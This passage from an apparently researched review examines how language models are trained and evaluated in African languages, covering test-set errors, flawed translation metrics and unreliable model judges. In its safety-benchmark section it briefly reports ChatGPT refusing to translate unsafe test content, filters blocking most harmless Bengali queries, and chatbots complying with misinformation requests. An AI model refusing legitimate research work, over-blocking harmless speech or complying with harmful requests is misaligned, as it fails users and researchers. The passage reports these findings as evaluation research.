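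Models sometimes improved in African languages outside the training text. In the main experiment, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models gained 4.4 and 2.7 points in these languages. Yu and colleagues suggest that Lingala may benefit from related languages such as Swahili and Kinyarwanda. But the gains were a small fraction of those from training on a language directly, so improving a model in Swahili and Hausa may not help speakers of smaller languages.

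### Fine-tuning on a few hundred questions

Fine-tuning needs far less data, but some of its gains have little to do with language. *Bridging the Gap* (Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, AAAI 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B in 11 African languages, one at a time. The training questions came from either a college medicine exam or Winogrande, a test in which the model works out whom a sentence refers to. Human translators had translated both sets from English. The team then tested the model on four other sets of questions.

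Scores rose by an average of 5.6% when the training and test languages were the same, and by 2.9% when they were two different African languages. About half the gain therefore did not require training in the test language. Questions in Shona cannot have taught the model much Igbo, so it probably learned something about the task, such as how to use the answer options.

Subject matter also made a large difference. After training on college medicine, same-language scores rose 17.4% on clinical knowledge, 9.4% on reading comprehension and 1.2% on Winogrande. The medical set had only 200 questions. Llama 3 70B had started at 40.6% on clinical knowledge in African languages, compared with 82.3% in English and the 25% expected from guessing.

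The choice of training questions affected scores more than a small increase in their number did. Alhanai and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how useful each medical question would be for training. Training on the highest-rated third gave scores 5.4% better than training on the lowest-rated third, while doubling the number of questions from 33 to 66 improved scores by 2.3%.

### Fine-tuning a small model to translate

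Wang, Ajibola and colleagues (2025), in *The African Languages Lab*, used much more data and a much smaller model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on all the sentence pairs they had for translating from English into each of 31 African languages. Its average chrF++ rose from 8.10 to 31.79. The Swahili score rose from 9.0 to 72.3, close to Google Translate's 75.8, but the Fon score fell slightly, from 10.6 to 9.5.

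Wang and colleagues report an average of 44.14 for Google Translate across the 22 languages that Google supported. The fine-tuned models averaged 36.4 on those 22 but beat Google in a few, including Twi (46.8 against 31.5) and Yorùbá (30.9 against 21.1).

Part of the average gain may again come from learning the task. The untrained model's outputs needed an average of more than six edits per reference word to match the reference translations, which suggests that it often kept writing long after it should have stopped. Some of these edit rates look unreliable, because the untrained model and Google Translate have exactly the same figure in Amharic and again in Tigrinya. But chrF++ also penalises unwanted extra text, so the rise from 8 to 32 probably overstates how much the model learned about the languages.

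### A tutoring test where the adapted models did worse

The strongest evidence against adapted models comes from *AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026), which tested models as tutors for English speakers learning one of ten African languages. GPT-5.2 judged whether the answers followed the request, taught the point fully, got the language and culture right, and read naturally. The first three models below are from the *AfriqueLLM* project.

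| Adapted model | Score | Ordinary model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueGemma-4B | 32.6 | Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 |
| AfriqueLlama-8B | 33.4 | Llama 3 8B | 58.5 |
| AfriqueGemma-12B | 32.3 | Gemma 3 12B | 59.9 |

Even Llama 3.2 1B scored 50.7. Belay and colleagues suggest two reasons: the adapted models had trained on code, mathematics and synthetic text, and the tutoring was in English, which the extra training did not aim to improve.

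A simpler explanation is that the two groups of models had different training. The ordinary models had instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests instead of continuing a text. Belay and colleagues describe every model in the comparison as instruction-tuned, but Yu and colleagues state that theirs were not. An untuned model given a student's question may write another question or carry on the conversation by itself. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether continued pretraining damaged the models' knowledge of Hausa or Yorùbá. It does show that such a model needs further training before a developer can release it to users, and that training would also have to include safety training.

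Belay and colleagues then trained two of the ordinary models. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write tutoring conversations for the models to imitate, based on dictionaries with 194,792 entries. They also paired better answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro with worse ones from small Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. The judge's score rose from 58.5 to 69.9 for Llama 3 8B and from 59.9 to 65.9 for Gemma 3 12B. The test conversations came from the same process as the training ones, so the models may gain less with real students.

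Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, raised Llama's chrF++ score by only 0.4 points on its own. Training it to imitate good conversations raised the score by 3.0 points, and doing both raised it by 4.5. Belay and colleagues argue that preference training cannot supply language knowledge that a model lacks. Developers use the same two methods in safety training, so preference pairs in Hausa may also achieve little in a model with weak Hausa. However, the tutoring answers were in English, and the study did not measure refusals.

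### Where the results bear on toxicity and spelling

None of these experiments used hateful or abusive text. The most direct evidence on training data and toxicity is still that pretraining on Nigerian tweets improved detection of hate on Nigerian Twitter, and that training on social media text or on several languages together improved results on *AfriHate*. The findings on names apply by analogy, because hate speech also refers to local people, parties and ethnic groups. Labelled posts from a neighbouring language might therefore be more useful than English ones. But the same insult can mean different things in neighbouring countries, as *shoga* does in Kenya and Tanzania, so shared words could cause errors.

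The results also provide little evidence about whether a model converts African languages into something like English internally, because they all compare training data with test scores. Oppong and colleagues did measure models' hidden states, but only the signal linked to refusing harmful requests, so their measurements don't show how a model processes ordinary Hausa or judges an insult in it.

Character-based translation scores reflect spelling more directly, because a model must write the right letters to score well. Yu and colleagues compared their models with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on 812 health documents per language pair. They scored translations from English using a version of chrF for longer texts.

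| Target language | Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | Fine-tuned on health documents | AfriqueLlama-8B | AfriqueQwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 10.3 | 27.6 | 41.4 | 42.0 |
| Hausa | 19.5 | 49.7 | 62.0 | 62.8 |
| Swahili | 28.7 | 64.1 | 74.4 | 75.7 |
| Yorùbá | 16.7 | 50.3 | 46.3 | 47.4 |
| isiZulu | 14.2 | 47.0 | 68.1 | 68.2 |

The models with continued pretraining scored at least 10 points higher in every language except Yorùbá, where they scored lower. In the opposite direction, from Yorùbá into English, AfriqueQwen-14B scored 70.8 and the model fine-tuned on health documents scored 68.9, so the larger model seems to have more trouble writing Yorùbá than reading it.

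Missing tone marks could explain this, because a model that trains on more Yorùbá from the web may learn to leave them out. If the reference translations include all the marks, the output would get a much lower chrF score, as unmarked Limbum did. The health documents would have trained the other model on the spelling used in the test. Yu and colleagues do not report errors in marks separately, so this remains a hypothesis.

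## Errors in test sets, metrics and automatic judges

A system that writes correct Yorùbá loses points if the reference translation has a wrong tone mark. For *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022), a native-speaking linguist checked a random 57% of the Yorùbá text in FLORES-101, an earlier version of the FLORES-200 translation test. The linguist found wrong tone marks, misspellings, words with several spellings, and borrowed words that did not follow Yorùbá conventions. The check did not cover meaning.

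### Corrections to FLORES in four languages

FLORES consists of English sentences from Wikipedia that translators put into each language. For FLORES-101, reviewers scored a fifth of the translations in each language and accepted them if they scored at least 90 out of 100. For *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024), native speakers compared the translations with the English and corrected them. They worked on both public parts of the test: dev, which is used while building a system, and devtest, which is normally used to report results.

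| Language and part | Sentences changed | Edits per 100 words in changed sentences | Edits per 100 words in the whole part (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa, dev | 63.4% | 19.2 | 12.2 |
| Hausa, devtest | 6.9% | 40.4 | 2.8 |
| Northern Sotho, dev | 6.7% | 22.4 | 1.5 |
| Northern Sotho, devtest | 6.1% | 21.2 | 1.3 |
| Xitsonga, devtest | 8.2% | 20.9 | 1.7 |
| isiZulu, dev | 19.1% | 17.2 | 3.3 |
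| isiZulu, devtest | 22.3% | 23.6 | 5.3 |

The last column multiplies the two before it, on the assumption that changed sentences are about as long as the others.

Some errors changed the meaning. The Hausa text translated the name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood as *Iyayen Tsararru*, literally "planned parents". A Northern Sotho sentence about a Caesarean section implied that Nadia was both the baby and the patient. Other errors were inconsistencies. The isiZulu text used three words for January. The Hausa text often had plain letters in place of hooked ones, so a system that used the correct letters lost points.

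The errors in the Hausa test set may also have hidden failures in the systems being tested. Several wrong word choices matched Google Translate's output, and Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that a program produced much of the Hausa text. If so, a system that makes the same mistakes gets credit for them.

Abdulmumin and colleagues did not re-score any translation system, so we can only estimate the effect on scores. On the changed Hausa dev sentences, the old and corrected texts had a BLEU of 72.0 against each other. A system that produced the corrected text exactly would therefore score about 72 instead of 100 on those sentences against the old references. Real systems match their references much less closely, so they would lose less. GPT-4.1's translation score on AfroBench-Lite was 25.8 points lower for African languages than for English, and errors in one to five words per 100 cannot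 explain most of that gap.

The ninefold difference between the two Hausa parts may have arisen because the correctors fixed small faults, such as missing hooks, in dev but only serious ones in devtest, where they changed fewer sentences much more heavily. If so, devtest still has many small errors. Having two speakers correct the same sentences independently could settle this and would also show how many of the changes are matters of taste.

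### Several tests from the same sentences

Errors in FLORES affect other tests too. SIB-200 adds topic labels to FLORES sentences, and Belebele adds multiple-choice questions about FLORES passages. Both came out before FLORES was corrected. Azime and colleagues compared world regions on four tests (language identification, topic sorting, reading comprehension and translation) that all use FLORES text, so Africa's low scores on them are not four independent pieces of evidence for the gap. Three of the seven tests in AfroBench-Lite also use FLORES text, and Somide counted tokens per word on FLORES sentences.

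Translation errors probably affect some tasks more than others. A model can identify the topic of a sentence about Planned Parenthood even if the name is wrong. But it may be unable to answer a question about which organisation lost its funding, and this will be counted as a failure to understand Hausa. Native speakers could find such questions by taking the Belebele test. If several of them miss a question that English speakers get right, the translation is probably wrong.

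### What translated tests leave out

An accurately translated question can still be a poor test. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, point to an earlier benchmark that asks for the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving. The question therefore cannot test knowledge of the region.

Translation can change the harm a safety test is meant to measure. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety. Native speakers wrote all the material in only eight of the 37, and most of the rest mix native, translated and machine-written text. ChatGPT refused to translate some of the unsafe content for one Chinese and English safety test and softened some unsafe answers. Another test's Bengali translations had an error rate of 71%, which fell to 12% after model rewriting and human correction.

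Translated tests also keep the original harm categories. An Indonesian benchmark has seven categories that the common Western lists lack, including regional separatism.

Testing models on translated questions mostly hides failures. The Indonesian researchers found that models gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and local languages than in formal Indonesian. But Oppong and colleagues saw little effect from rewriting translated questions, so a fair comparison would need native speakers to write harmful requests from scratch on the same subjects as a translated set. Researchers could then compare how often the same model fails on each set.

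Safety tests can also miss the opposite error, blocking harmless speech. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measure it. One of the five tested filters that block text that is statistically unusual according to a model, on the theory that attacks are unusual too. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages. Eighteen of the 27 benchmarks do not account for dialects or language mixing, so they would not reveal this problem.

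Mustafa and Wu's ratings are rough. A second reader who scored 12 of the 37 benchmarks gave exactly the same rating 51% of the time, and agreement was especially low on how much of the text was native (kappa 0.21).

### Choosing an answer and explaining it

Uzor and colleagues built a test, CAB-Igbo, from Igbo community sources. It has 296 questions on subjects such as kinship, funerals and proverbs, in English and Igbo. Each question has two forms. In one, the model chooses from four answers, and in the other, it explains in its own words. A native-speaking linguist scored the explanations for 59 questions.

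On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, scored 97.2% and 26.0%. Multiple-choice scores miss most of the failures because a model can often eliminate the wrong options without knowing the culture. For example, one proverb says that people share first with the extended family and then with the nuclear family. One of the wrong options has people divide everything into equal individual portions, which is an unlikely meaning for a proverb about family.

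These figures may overstate the gap because they depend on one rater. For each of the 1,415 answers, the rater gave the same score for cultural accuracy as for cultural richness. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer cannot be rich, but an accurate answer can still be sparse, so the rater may not have separated the two. Ratings from a second native speaker would show how much the scores depend on one person's strictness.

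The multiple-choice scores also overstated how often models failed, because blank responses counted as wrong. The gpt-oss models reason before they answer, and their reasoning and answer together were limited to 300 tokens. As a result, gpt-oss 20B returned nothing for 60.5% of its multiple-choice questions. When it did answer, it was right 97.0% of the time with the options in their original order. Uzor and colleagues reran the blank questions for the larger gpt-oss 120B with a higher limit, and the model answered all of them. Researchers who don't know Igbo can find this kind of error by checking the raw output.

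### Where metrics and native speakers disagree

BLEU and chrF++ penalise a good translation that uses different words from the reference. Other metrics are meant to compare meaning. BERTScore uses a language model to turn the words of the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the lists are. COMET is a model trained on people's ratings to predict a translation's quality from the source sentence, the translation and the reference. The usual versions of BERTScore and COMET depend on XLM-R, whose training text included Hausa but not Fongbe (also called Fon), a language with about 2.3 million speakers.

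*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) tested four models on translating up to 10,000 English sentences into each language. Three people per language then rated 50 translations from each of the best three models on a scale of 1 to 5. The automatic scores in the table come from 2,500 sentences.

| Model and language | Human rating | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET | BERTScore |
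|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Hausa | 4.46 | 14.19 | 38.37 | 0.587 | 0.876 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Hausa | 4.19 | 15.75 | 40.39 | 0.597 | 0.878 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Hausa | 3.37 | 13.51 | 38.50 | 0.584 | 0.877 |
| GPT-4o mini, Fongbe | 1.05 | 1.87 | 9.00 | 0.375 | 0.860 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Fongbe | 1.03 | 4.97 | 15.60 | 0.365 | 0.884 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Fongbe | 2.20 | 7.18 | 18.63 | 0.356 | 0.880 |

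BERTScore almost completely hides poor output. It scored Claude's Fongbe slightly higher than its Hausa, though human raters found the Fongbe nearly worthless and the Hausa good. The cause seems to be XLM-R, the model behind the metric, which represented any two texts in the same language almost identically (similarity above 0.99). COMET has a similar fault in Fongbe, where it gave its highest score, 0.432, to Qwen2.5-7B. That model had a BLEU of only 0.53 and did so badly on the overlap metrics that the researchers left it out of the human evaluation.

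BLEU understated the systems' quality in Hausa. Scores of 14 or 15 suggest failure, but raters gave the same systems between 3.4 and 4.5 out of 5.

Adjovi and colleagues conclude that BLEU and chrF++ agree perfectly with people in Fongbe (a rank correlation of 1) but poorly in Hausa (0.5). Their own rankings don't support this. In Fongbe, the raters ranked Gemini first, GPT-4o mini second and Claude third, while BLEU put Claude second. With two of three systems swapped, the rank correlation is

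1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (3 × 8) = 0.5

which is the same as BLEU's figure for Hausa. The correlations may come from the 50 rated sentences instead of the 2,500, but three systems are too few in any case. A metric that ranked them at random would match the raters perfectly one time in six.

Testing more sentences does not make up for bad references. When Adjovi and colleagues checked 50 reference pairs, the average quality was 2.94 out of 5. One Fongbe reference was Chinese written in Latin letters, and another was unreadable because of an encoding fault. With 10,000 sentences, every difference in BLEU between systems was statistically significant, but the Hausa raters preferred GPT-4o mini to Claude, which had the higher BLEU.

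The study also recommends using at least 2,500 sentences, partly because Claude's Hausa BLEU was 2.84 on 1,000 sentences and 14.91 on 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 would almost never be that far off by chance, so a processing error is more likely, such as pairing translations with the wrong references. A Hausa speaker who read 20 of the pairs would have noticed such an error.

### A metric trained on African languages

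Researchers can improve a metric like COMET by training it on ratings of translations into African languages. An early attempt, *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023), had few ratings for African languages and trained its metric on ratings for better-resourced ones. *SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 63,000 ratings of news translations in 13 language pairs. Two native speakers per pair scored each translation from 0 to 100 for how well it preserved the meaning. The researchers then trained AfroXLMR-76L to predict those scores.

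The table shows rank correlations with the native speakers' scores. The first column shows how well the two speakers agreed on 300 translations that both rated.

| Translation into | Two speakers | chrF++ | COMET | SSA-COMET | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.476 | 0.402 | 0.405 | 0.502 | 0.471 |
| Yorùbá | 0.520 | 0.436 | 0.349 | 0.558 | 0.524 |
| Amharic | 0.653 | 0.441 | 0.548 | 0.629 | 0.605 |
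| Twi | 0.772 | 0.502 | 0.328 | 0.700 | 0.710 |
| Wolof | 0.648 | 0.572 | 0.304 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| Emakhuwa (Mozambique) | 0.580 | 0.414 | 0.198 | 0.327 | 0.487 |

Ordinary COMET did worse than simple character counting in eight of the ten languages tested. SSA-COMET did better than both in every language except Emakhuwa, which AfroXLMR-76L was not pretrained on. In Hausa and Yorùbá, SSA-COMET agreed with the speakers about as well as they agreed with each other, so their ratings could not be used to identify a better metric.

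The speakers agreed so little on isiZulu (0.107) and Igbo (0.253) that Li and colleagues left both languages out of the test. As a result, nobody has shown that SSA-COMET works for either, but Yu and colleagues used it to score translation in 20 African languages, including these two.

Li and colleagues also removed ratings that strongly conflicted with chrF, for example when a translation ranked in the top fifth by human rating and the bottom fifth by character overlap. This probably caught some careless ratings, but it also removed good translations that happened to use different words, which are the cases where chrF fails. The correlations for chrF++ are therefore probably too high.

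Because the raters judged only meaning, SSA-COMET may not penalise missing diacritics. chrF++ penalises missing marks heavily, but a single wrong tone barely changes its score. *AfriScience-MT* (2026), a translation benchmark, reports both kinds of score because a large gap between them can reveal fluent text that does not match the source. Neither score can replace a native speaker who checks meaning and spelling separately.

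### Language models as judges

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched SSA-COMET on average when its prompt included five rated translations as examples. Without examples, the language models that Li and colleagues tested did much worse. Researchers increasingly use models as judges without checking them in the language concerned. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used a model as a judge in several languages or in a low-resource one. Eight of them, including one that had three commercial models score Yorùbá answers, never compared the judge with human or reference labels in any language. Other papers in the review checked the judge only in English, where it is least likely to fail.

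Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 1,238 of the CAB-Igbo explanations written by other models. It agreed closely with the linguist on language quality (a weighted kappa of 0.83) but hardly at all on cultural accuracy (below 0.12), where it was far too lenient. The agreement on language quality may be partly due to easy cases, because two small Llama models often fell into repetition when the question was in Igbo, and a judge needs little Igbo to notice that.

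GPT-5.2 was too harsh a judge in Belay and colleagues' tutoring study. Native speakers of ten African languages rated 100 sample answers and consistently scored them higher than GPT-5.2 did on most criteria, including linguistic and cultural accuracy. The differences were larger in Yorùbá and isiZulu than in most of the other languages. Because some automatic judges are too harsh and others too lenient, we can't correct for their errors in African languages by adjusting every score in the same direction.

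An automatic judge can make much the same mistakes each time it is run, so repeating the test can't replace a human check. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) used a model judge to mark passages in AI-generated stories and sort them into categories. Over three runs, the judge's Hausa markings matched each other with an F1 of 0.82. Against the passages that people had marked, its F1 was 0.08 for exact matches and 0.20 when partial overlaps counted.

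Weaker judges are not even consistent. *BabelJudge* (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B choose the better of two answers, then swapped their order. In Swahili, the model chose the same answer both times in 48% of cases, about what chance would give. Swapping the order is an easy way to find an unreliable judge without a Swahili speaker. But a judge that passes this test can still be wrong, as the Hausa stories show.

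High overall agreement between automatic judges and people can also be misleading. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three model judges decided whether a chatbot had complied with requests for misinformation. They agreed with people more than 85% of the time in most languages, but less often and less consistently in Igbo. If a chatbot complies with 90 of 100 requests, a judge that always answers "complied" would agree with people 90% of the time without detecting any refusals.

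A more useful check is to have native speakers label a sample of answers, then work out how often the judge flags the harmful ones (its detection rate) and the harmless ones (its false alarm rate). Researchers can use these two rates to correct the judge's total:

true harmful share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 20% of a chatbot's answers in both English and Hausa, with a false alarm rate of 5% in each, but detects 90% of harmful answers in English and only 50% in Hausa. The true harmful share is then (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 18%, in English and (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ (0.50 − 0.05), or about 33%, in Hausa, even though the judge flags the same share in both languages.

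The sample needs about 100 harmful answers to estimate the detection rate to within ten points. Speakers should also record whether the chatbot understood each request, so that a failure to understand does not count as safety. If the judge flags harmful and harmless answers at the same rate, as GPT-4o nearly did with Ibrahim and colleagues' Amharic comments, its verdicts contain no information about harm and the formula divides by zero.
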